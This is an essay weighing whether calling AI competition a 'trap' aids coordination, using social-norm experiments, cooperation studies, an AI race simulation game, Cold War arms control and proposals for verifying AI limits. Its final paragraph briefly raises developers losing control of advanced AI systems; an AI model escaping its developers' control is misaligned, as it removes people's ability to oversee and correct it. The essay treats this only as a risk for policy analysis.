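In a 1974 study described in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, people who thought a game represented "international negotiations" cooperated more than those who thought it represented "economic bargaining". Either description could plausibly apply to AI competition.

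### Saying that everyone does it

Calling AI competition a collective-action trap describes the situation and also tells people what others are doing. The usual evidence that this can backfire comes from Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors pocket pieces of fossilised wood. The park's signs told visitors that thefts came to 14 tons a year, "mostly a small piece at a time".

In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested other signs there. Over five weeks, 2,655 visitors walked three of the park's paths. The researchers placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each path for two hours at a time, rotated four signs among the paths, and counted the missing pieces.

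| Message on the sign | Pieces laid out | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors who read that many others had taken wood stole almost five times as large a share as those who read a plain request not to take any. Cialdini and colleagues distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people commonly approve or disapprove of. They argue that people who read a message condemning a common bad behavior also learn from it that the behavior is common.

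The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Visitors stole only 19 pieces under the least effective sign and 5 under the most effective. The difference in theft between telling visitors that many had stolen and telling them that most had not could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.166). The paper reports no condition without a sign, so it can't show whether telling people about theft was worse than telling them nothing.

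A similar test in California's Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks did include paths without a sign. According to the summary in Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9% of hikers left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7% when a sign told them that many past visitors had, and about 5% when a sign asked them not to. The sign describing past visitors worked less well than the request but better than no sign, perhaps because it also mentioned the damage to the vegetation. A speaker who describes an AI race without asking for anything may be making a similar mistake, but these results do not suggest that saying nothing would be better.

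Nobody tested a sign that both told visitors many people take wood and asked them not to. Most versions of the trap description combine a statement about what others do with a request to act differently. Leo Gao's statement that no one will stop alone came with a call to coordinate, so neither extreme in the Arizona experiment quite matches it.

Cialdini and colleagues also faulted the park for not telling visitors that fewer than 5% of them took wood when they had the chance. An earlier field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, measured a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. A small share of about a million visitors a year still removes tons of wood, so the park could have truthfully described the damage and also said that thieves were a small minority. AI companies cannot say that only a small minority of them are racing,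 since most of the leading developers are. They could truthfully say how many of their employees have signed a call for limits, which would use a descriptive norm to encourage restraint.

Warnings about pressure can backfire in other settings too. Cialdini and colleagues cite a school programme in which pupils practised refusing their classmates' offers of alcohol and came away believing that drinking was more common than they had thought. The exercise implied that such offers were frequent. Engineers who sit through many discussions of how to resist competitive pressure could likewise conclude that racing is more common among rival companies than they had thought.

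The park kept its signs about the scale of the theft because visitors had told rangers that this information would make them less likely to steal. Administrators gave those statements more weight than the experiment. The Israeli flight instructors also misjudged how a game's name affects players. So when people in the AI industry report that talk of a race has no effect on them, their reports are weak evidence that it has none.

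### Learning to expect selfishness

Economics students hear a good deal about prisoner's dilemmas, so comparing them with other students is a rough test of how learning to see the world that way affects people. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students meet in small groups and then play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in private. Each player received $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received $3 and the other player nothing. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%.

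That comparison doesn't show whether economics made the students less cooperative or whether less cooperative people choose economics. Frank and his co-authors therefore also surveyed students at Cornell University in September and again in December. They asked the students what they would do if they found an envelope containing $100, or if a supplier forgot to bill them for a computer, and what they expected others to do. One group was taking introductory economics with a specialist in game theory, another was taking it with a specialist in economic development, and a third was taking astronomy. The game theorist's students tended to become the most cynical over the term. This is only suggestive evidence of a training effect, because the students were not randomly assigned to their courses and the questions were hypothetical.

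Later studies found evidence against the idea that studying economics makes people less cooperative. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, and students in other classes returned 31%. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, where students choose each term whether to give to two funds for needy students. They concluded that economics students gave less because less generous people chose the subject, not because studying it changed them. People who say cynical things about others, or who play a laboratory game as they think their teachers would, can still return a stranger's money.

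Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005) that theories of selfish behaviour can become self-fulfilling in three ways. Managers design institutions to suit selfish people, selfishness comes to look normal, and the theory's vocabulary shapes how people see their choices. For example, an employer who assumes that staff will shirk may watch them so closely that they do only the work being monitored. If this is right, a government that treats a rival as certain to race may adopt policies, such as secrecy and export bans, that leave the rival little reason not to race.

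Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss (2009) replied that a theory cannot make just anything true. The world and human nature limit which beliefs can survive when people act on them, and theories often spread because they already describe something real. Their argument implies that talk of an AI trap could not keep companies racing for long if slowing down alone were profitable, since some company would try it and the others would notice. A belief is more likely to sustain itself in an assurance game. A company that races because it expects its rivals to race never finds out whether they would have held back, and its racing confirms their fears.

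In light of the Stockholm experiments, Mollerstrom's chapter suggests that critics such as Ferraro and his co-authors should worry less about how economists describe people's motives and more about how they describe people's beliefs. If an economics course does harm, it may be by teaching students to expect others to be selfish, which would lead even a generous student to defect first.

### What happens when the players talk

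The best experimental support for the view that the trap description helps coordination comes from studies in which people discuss a dilemma before they choose. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, concluded in his review *Social dilemmas* that two things lead people to cooperate. They must understand the nature of the dilemma, so that moral concerns as well as money can influence them, and they need some reason to believe that others will not defect. Calling AI competition a trap can help people understand the dilemma, but whether it also gives them reason to expect cooperation from others depends on what accompanies the description.

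Later meta-analyses found that discussion has a large effect on cooperation. David Sally (1995), covering experiments from 1958 to 1992, found that it raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-round games. Daniel Balliet (2010) found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

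The effects in these meta-analyses come from conversation between the players, who can make promises, ask questions and, when face to face, judge whether someone is sincere. An essay by a chief executive is closer to a written message that also goes to investors, voters and foreign governments. The meta-analyses therefore provide stronger support for in-person meetings between the heads of AI companies than for publishing accounts of why none of them will stop.

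Discussion works partly because so many people are willing to match what others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a common pot for each average amount the rest of their group might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. The 2023 experiment in Zurich used the same method and classed between 60% and 77% of players as conditional cooperators, depending on the name of the game, but the differences between the names were not significant.

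Matching what others give is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose three people in a group of four each contribute the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 12 points each, their contributions fall to 8, then 5.3, then 3.6. No one has become greedier, and giving the game a reassuring name would only have raised the starting point, not stopped the decline. The same arithmetic applies to a group of AI developers that includes one determined to race, unless the others can penalise it or cooperate without it.

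### Playing out the AI race

None of these experiments was about AI. The closest evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in the late 2010s. Teams play the United States, China and rival technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

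Each turn, every team chooses how to spend its research budget and takes up to two policy actions without knowing what the other teams are choosing. Teams can keep their choices secret. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but everybody can also lose, so the players can see from the rules that they might destroy themselves by competing.

Players usually raced, and those playing technology companies almost always did when research was public. These companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Deception was common. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research is complete, then continues to advance them in secret.

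Players often waited until the end of the game to negotiate, and talks under that pressure usually failed. When teams did draft a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then agreeing on treaties with strong verification. Even then, the game usually used a dice roll to decide whether the AI was safe, to represent how hard the technical problem is.

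At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least 25 games they were more than half of the players. They could have explained the trap to one another, so the teams did not race out of ignorance. On Dawes's account, they understood the trap but had no reason to trust the other teams, and the option of acting in secret gave them reasons not to.

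The games are weak evidence about causes, however. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions, and co-wrote the paper, which warns that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rest heavily on memory. The designers also built in the assumption that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. Most importantly, every group played a game about a race. Nobody ran a version with the same rules and a different description, so we can't tell whether people raced because of the incentives or because the game was presented as a race.

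### Expectations, and why companies may differ

Most of these findings fit the idea that many people prefer to cooperate with others who cooperate, and look for clues about what the others will do. The name of a game and a sign about past visitors are both clues, but a promise made in person is a much better one. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004) point out in *Friend or Foe* that conditional cooperators need some way to tell what sort of person they are facing before they choose.

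The account also explains why descriptions sometimes have no effect. In the Stockholm game, the player who disliked being ahead needed to be more than two-thirds sure that her partner would cooperate. Suppose all conditional cooperators are like her and everyone else always defects. If 60% of players are conditional cooperators, she can never be sure enough, whatever the game is called. If 77% are, they all cooperate when they expect each other to and all defect when they don't, so the game's name could lead to either outcome. Descriptions should matter most when enough parties are willing to cooperate for restraint to succeed, but they don't trust each other enough for it to succeed without help.

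In the experiments with taking turns, the name did not affect students who could respond to what their partner had done. This suggests that AI companies would depend less on descriptions if they could verify each other's actions. A company that can see that a rival has limited a training run has less need to interpret what the rival's chief executive meant by "race". Good verification would therefore reduce both the harm from gloomy descriptions and the benefit from hopeful ones.

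In all the laboratory dilemmas, the players knew the payoffs, so they already knew that selfish choices would leave everyone worse off. The experimenters varied only the label. The "Wall Street" label is closer to race-to-win rhetoric than to the trap description, since it suggests that people are out for themselves without suggesting that this is regrettable. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same facts about AI companies presented as a race to win, as a trap that all would like to escape, or without either description. It would then ask participants what they expect the companies to do and which limits they would support. A fourth version, with the trap and a named proposal for escaping it, would test whether the proposal makes the difference.

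Results from students playing for small sums may not apply to companies and governments, though the size of the stakes may be less of a problem than it seems. List (2006), in *Friend or Foe*, studied a television game show in which two contestants won money as a team, from $200 to more than $22,000, and then privately chose whether to share it or try to take it all. If both tried to take it, both left with nothing. That happened in nearly 25% of 117 games, which is what would happen if each contestant tried to take the money half the time. Many contestants therefore cooperated with more at stake than a student can win in a laboratory, although even the largest prize was tiny next to the value of a leading AI company.

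A bigger difference is that the effect of a name depends on guilt, fairness or some other reason not to exploit a partner, and a company may have nothing equivalent. Its directors answer to shareholders, and a chief executive who would feel bad about cheating a rival may have colleagues who would not. A law or a penalty has to restrain a company the way conscience restrains a student in an experiment. Without one, a company in a prisoner's dilemma will race regardless of what the competition is called.

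The players in a laboratory are also strangers who know almost nothing about each other, so a single word can influence them a lot. AI companies and governments have years of evidence about their rivals, including products, hiring, lobbying and broken promises, and one more interview may add little to it. But on questions they can't check, such as whether a rival would really stop if others did, they may know little more than the players did. The heads of the companies are also few enough, and know one another well enough, to talk face to face, which worked best in the experiments.

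## What nuclear and biological arms control shows

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union risked most of their populations, far more than the few dollars students can lose by trusting the wrong partner in a laboratory game. No court could enforce the two countries' promises to each other. Several leaders described the competition as a trap while they were still in it, and treaties followed some of their descriptions. Historians can't test whether those treaties would have happened without the speeches, but they know a good deal about who pushed for each agreement and why.

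### A speech against missile defence that announced one

In a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, US secretary of defense Robert McNamara argued against a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would fire missiles at incoming warheads. Many in Congress wanted an ABM system. McNamara argued that a heavy one would gain nothing, because the Soviet Union would add enough warheads to overwhelm it and the United States would have to respond in turn. He said each country could spend $4 billion, $40 billion or $400 billion and finish "at the same point of balance" (quoted in *The ABM Puzzle*, 2006).

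In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon highlights the passage that made McNamara's speech famous. McNamara said that whatever either side intended, its build-up would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race.

How far such a cycle goes depends on what each side expects. Suppose each country wants 200 missiles, plus one for every two it expects its rival to have. If both estimate correctly, they settle at 400 each. If each overestimates its rival's number by half, they settle at 800 each. McNamara described something similar when he told the editors that a groundless fear of Soviet production had led the United States to buy many more weapons than it needed. Yet according to the abridged text in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he also told them that planners must be "conservative"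 in all their estimates of an enemy, which is the practice that leads to 800 missiles each in this example.

Then he announced that the government would build a light ABM system against the missiles that China might soon have, with production starting at the end of the year. He warned that "pressures will develop to expand it" into a heavy system against the Soviet Union. In the following weeks the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and leading senators called it the first step towards such a system.

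Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, made the contradiction a standard puzzle for students of government with his article *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara listed several pressures, including a new Soviet ABM system around Moscow, faster Soviet missile-building than American intelligence had forecast, and Chinese progress. Time's *The ABM* added that an election year was close. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) reports that President Johnson feared conservatives would punish him if he limited American ABMs without a Soviet limit. McNamara's clear public description of the arms race therefore did not stop his own government from adding to it by deploying an ABM system.

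Three months earlier, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara had told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. A caption published by the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Players in laboratory games cooperate more after talking face to face, but they already agree on what the payoffs are. McNamara and Kosygin did not, because Kosygin saw missile defence as a way of saving lives. Kerry Kartchner, an American arms negotiator quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, found "little evidence" that McNamara had considered how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons.

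### How the treaty came about

The Soviet Union turned down Johnson's first proposal to limit ABMs and agreed to talk only when he was about to leave office. The talks began in November 1969 under President Nixon, who had promised voters he would restore American superiority. In Maurer's account, the treaty owed little to any shared belief among the officials who shaped it that they were caught in a trap.

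Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics would eventually produce a far better anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system than anything the Soviets could build. They proposed a system called Safeguard, with twelve major sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved funding for the first phase, with the vice president breaking a 50–50 tie. By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites any time soon. They began to favor a treaty that strictly limited ABM systems, because it would hold the Soviets to the level that Congress would allow the United States.

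In the payoffs used earlier, Laird and Packard wanted to race alone, worth 3. Congress had ruled that out, so they had to choose between holding back alone, worth 0, and holding back together, worth 2, and they chose the treaty. The State Department and the arms-control agency wanted the treaty because they thought ABMs were dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two bases, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

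Laird and Packard regretted the offer when they thought Congress might pay for more. In 1971 the United States demanded four bases for every Soviet one, then two for one. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two bases, later reduced to one. The Pentagon insisted on keeping the right to do research and on a clause that let either side withdraw. The United States used that clause to leave the treaty in 2002.

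The action-reaction argument probably mattered most in the Senate. Krepon writes that arms controllers' worry about the cycle added momentum to the campaigns against missile defence, and because the vote was tied, even a small influence could have affected the result. But senators had other reasons, including the cost, the Vietnam War and constituents who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their suburbs. If the argument worked, it did so by persuading the people who controlled the budget. Their refusal to fund missile defence then made a treaty attractive to officials who had never accepted the argument.

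Moscow's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish. The National Security Archive says Moscow opposed an ABM race and worked hard to avoid one, which would put it in an assurance game on this point. By then, both governments could also count each other's sites without permission. Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze nuclear missiles had failed, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the later success to better spy satellites.

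The limits applied only to some weapons. Neither the ABM Treaty nor the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from putting several warheads on each missile, and both countries did so through the 1970s.

### The test ban and the Freeze

President Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963 is a better case for the hopeful view. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union were caught in a "vicious and dangerous cycle" of suspicion and new weapons. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Kennedy could keep or withdraw this pledge without anyone else's agreement, and any state that tested in the atmosphere would spread detectable radioactive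 debris. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. On 25 July the negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water.

The agreement came only six weeks after Kennedy's speech, but much of the willingness to reach it was there before he spoke. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, voters in many countries feared fallout, and both superpowers had just finished large test series. They had been negotiating a test ban on and off since 1958. The speech may have shown Soviet officials that Kennedy was serious, but it did not start the process.

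The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Testing moved underground, and each country carried out more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign put the argument for mutual restraint to the public. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, and the movement it started demanded a "mutual and verifiable" halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York for a freeze, and that autumn voters approved it in most of the states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did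 not. President Reagan opposed the freeze, saying that it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and in March 1983 he announced a new missile defence programme.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Maurer writes that the disarmament movement found willing partners in both men, and the movement's supporters credit it with helping to end the rivalry. Hawks instead credit the deployment of such American missiles in Europe, which began in 1983. The treaty also came two years after Gorbachev took power. Still, the campaign showed that millions of people could hear both superpowers described as stuck in a race and respond by demanding an agreement. This counts against the fear that ordinary listeners will resign themselves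 to racing.

### Whether there was a race

Other talk about the arms race did drive a build-up. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians and officials warned of a "missile gap" that would leave the country open to attack. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 long-range missiles, which meant the gap was in America's favour. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, and the National Security Archive traces the first pressure for an ABM system to the same scare.

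Warnings of a missile gap were race-to-win rhetoric, since they urged the country to catch up. They can't explain the whole build-up. In December 1962, more than a year after the gap had disappeared, McNamara privately told Kennedy that his method was to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it". By 1967 officials were trying to prevent another scare. The State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Posts* told diplomats that the Soviets had no lead in strategic technology, including ABMs.

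Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, attacked the whole action-reaction account in 1974. He began *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* by complaining that the phrase "arms race" was "remarkably unclear", since it could refer to budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, which did not all move together. His main target was the belief that Americans always overestimated Soviet plans and therefore overbuilt. In the second part of the article, he called this belief "received doctrine" and said it was false. He compared official forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that the actual numbers were usually higher than forecast. He argued that there was no race between "parties moving in quite different directions". The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* quotes this line to sum up his view that the Soviets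 were rushing ahead while the Americans fell back.

In the missile example, a country that plans against only 80% of its rival's real force settles at about 333 missiles if its rival does the same, compared with 800 under overestimation. So whether fear drives a spiral depends on whether countries overestimate or underestimate their rivals, and that can change. Americans overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and underestimated them a few years later. McNamara's draft memorandum supports Wohlstetter's claim that the Soviets were building faster than intelligence had forecast. It also supports critics who thought McNamara was overbuilding, because the Soviets were building no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the Pentagon had based its own programme.

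In *Apes on a Treadmill* (1975), Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who later ran arms control for President Carter, argued that building new weapons to gain bargaining strength would only lead the Soviets to match them. He proposed that the United States try holding back first and call on Moscow to do the same. "We can be first off the treadmill," he wrote. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, disagreed about how Moscow would behave. "When we slow down, the Soviets build up," he said.

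If Brown was right, the two countries were in the mixed case, in which one side races whatever the other does. The trap description is then wrong about that side, and a rival that acts on it invites that side to race alone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a hawkish American research group, makes a similar argument. It counts cases where American action led to Soviet inaction and American inaction to Soviet action, and concludes that the United States never led an action-reaction race. But the ABM agreement is hard to reconcile with Brown's rule, since the Soviets accepted low limits on a weapon they had already begun to deploy. The superpowers seem to have played different games over different weapons, so saying in general that they were in a trap was bound to be wrong about some of those weapons.

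### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He did so without waiting for an agreement, and he did not describe a trap that required others to move first. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unpredictable, that they added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The public was also angry about the use of herbicides in Vietnam and about an accident in Utah that had killed thousands of sheep near an army test site.

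In the model with a prize and a catastrophe, this is the case in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It shows that rivals can agree on limits without first describing themselves as caught in a race.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its former directors, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, so Nixon's unilateral renunciation of biological weapons had not reassured him.

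Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not depend on Soviet honesty, because he had judged them nearly useless to the United States, though critics of unilateral restraint take the case as proof that a rival will exploit it. The convention failed because violators had almost no chance of being caught, not because the United States had acted unilaterally. When detection is that unlikely, no penalty is large enough to make restraint the better choice for a government that wants the weapon.

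Inspections would have been hard because the vats that grow anthrax can also grow vaccines, and a small team can work on weapons in an ordinary laboratory. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets but still fail to catch cheats.

### What inspectors may see

The American objection of 2001 is an example of a general problem, which is that inspectors learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, since a government that means to comply could simply let the other side look. If inspections revealed only whether a government was complying, they argue, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

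In Coe and Vaynman's model, one government may arm and another may watch it. Suppose that an attempt to arm costs 1 and succeeds with probability λ in any period, that success is worth 20 more than getting caught, and that keeping the deal is worth 5. The cheat loses the 5 if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if monitors catch it first, which they do with probability τ. Ignoring the lower value of later gains, the deal holds if

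[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × 5 ≥ 20λ − 1

The monitors have to catch half of all attempts if λ is 20%, and 73% if λ rises to 25%. This required detection rate sets the minimum openness for a deal. The maximum is the point at which the watching side learns so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild its rival than to keep the deal. If that point comes when monitors can catch 60% of attempts, a deal is possible at a λ of 20% but not at 25%.

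Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Most of their cases come from two of the periods:

| Negotiation | What monitors needed to see | How they could see it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1920s and 1930s | Huge ships that took years to build | Spies and newspapers | Limits |
| Armies and aircraft, same years | Reserves and factories with civilian uses | Intrusive inspections | No limits |
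| Missile freeze, 1964 | Missile forces | Satellites not yet good enough | No limits |
| Strategic arms talks, 1972 | Fixed silos | Satellites | Limits |
| INF missiles, 1980–83 | Small mobile missiles | Inspections anywhere at any time | No limits |
| INF missiles, 1985–87 | The same missiles | Narrower inspections | Treaty |

Britain blocked inspections of land and air forces between the wars because it was hiding weakness. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that inspections would make France stop trusting its promise of protection. In the first round of INF negotiations, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept this themselves. The later version gave inspectors access to one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing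 missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Their third period is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting plots against him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. So refusing access to inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the inspected party has other secrets to protect.

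The battleship treaty of 1922 is also the best historical case for calling a competition a trap, because the description came with terms that others could check. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by saying that "one program inevitably leads to another". He then named the ships that the United States would scrap and those he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap, and the powers signed within three months. Hughes had advantages that a chief executive today would lack. His country could outbuild the others if the talks failed, and American codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegation.

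Coe and Vaynman's theory leaves some things unexplained. The Soviet view of the risks of inspection changed between the two INF rounds partly because Gorbachev's government decided that the generals had been covering up waste. A leader who wants a deal may come to think inspections are harmless, so politics may have changed the Soviet assessment. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* holds that both sides must be open to a bargain before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, also looks to domestic politics. According to the New Books Network summary (2026), it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

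Unlike satellite monitoring, inspections also last only as long as the host allows them. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Some parts of AI resemble battleships and others resemble aircraft factories. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that take a year or more to build and use as much electricity as a large town. Very few companies can make the chips. Satellite images, power records and sales records could therefore help verify a limit on the number of chips or the size of data centres without on-site inspections.

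Such records do not show what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast for nuclear weapons. Monitors can watch the few large plants that make bomb material, but a country that has the material can quickly turn it into a weapon at any of its military bases, so checking that step requires far more intrusion.

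Researchers have proposed ways to check how chips are used. A developer could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if the copy changes. Inspectors would rerun the training for randomly chosen intervals on a trusted computer and check whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 2% of the intervals and the inspectors reran 100, they would have an 87% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. The method works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, because a developer could otherwise train a secret model on undeclared ones.

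Rerunning the training requires the model, the data and the code, which are a company's most valuable secrets and possibly a state's. One answer, similar to the INF sensor, is to keep the trusted computer inside the developer's own building, sealed by both sides, and have it give the inspectors only a yes or a no. A 2025 RAND working paper led by Mauricio Baker describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One builds security features into the chips, two attach monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and his colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify such rules, but that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against people trying to defeat them. The embedded evaluators that AI companies began to promise in 2026 would be among the methods that rely on people.

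Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, are more doubtful about anything that resembles a traditional treaty. In that collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They build on *Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article about technologies with both civilian and military uses. Arms control is easiest when outsiders can tell the two uses apart, or when the technology is used in only a small part of the economy and the armed forces. AI meets neither condition, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and companies and armies use them everywhere. A thorough inspection would therefore expose both military and economic secrets.

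Vaynman and Volpe propose a less restrictive plan, in which leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. The plan would make later limits easier to check but would not slow AI development.

Their objection is strongest against limits on what AI systems do or who uses them. A cap on the size of training runs, or on the chips available for them, would give monitors fewer and larger things to check. But it would weaken over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, after three years a run at a fixed cap could achieve what would have taken eight times as much computing power at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each would need to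 know how good the other's methods had become, which neither would want to reveal.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

McNamara's argument for stopping depended on there being a point at which a country had enough weapons. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons and that 400 of them could destroy half of Soviet industry and a third of the population. Beyond that point, extra missiles added nothing. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a more capable system may always benefit its owner. Governments could therefore agree that they were in a trap and still disagree about where it would be safe to stop.

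Unlike ballistic missiles, AI is sold to the public. A limit on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might delay medicines and other benefits, so more people have a reason to oppose it. Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on tanks and aircraft easy to check by banning motor vehicles altogether, but that this would have done unbearable harm to civilians. A ban on all large data centres would be similarly easy to check and similarly harmful.

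A trained model is a file that a thief can copy and run on far fewer chips than its training required, whereas a stolen warhead cannot be copied. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, since a laboratory can grow large amounts of anthrax from one vial. AI has also advanced much faster than negotiators usually work. Nearly five years passed between McNamara's speech and the ABM Treaty, and an AI limit that took that long would apply to obsolete systems. Governments that wait for perfect verification before they talk would lose the time in which a simple cap on chips could still work. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could at least let them start talking.

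Another difference makes restraint easier for AI than for missiles. A missile in its silo does not threaten its owner, but developers of advanced AI could lose control of their own systems. A government that took this danger seriously enough would, like Nixon, have a reason to hold back regardless of what its rival did.

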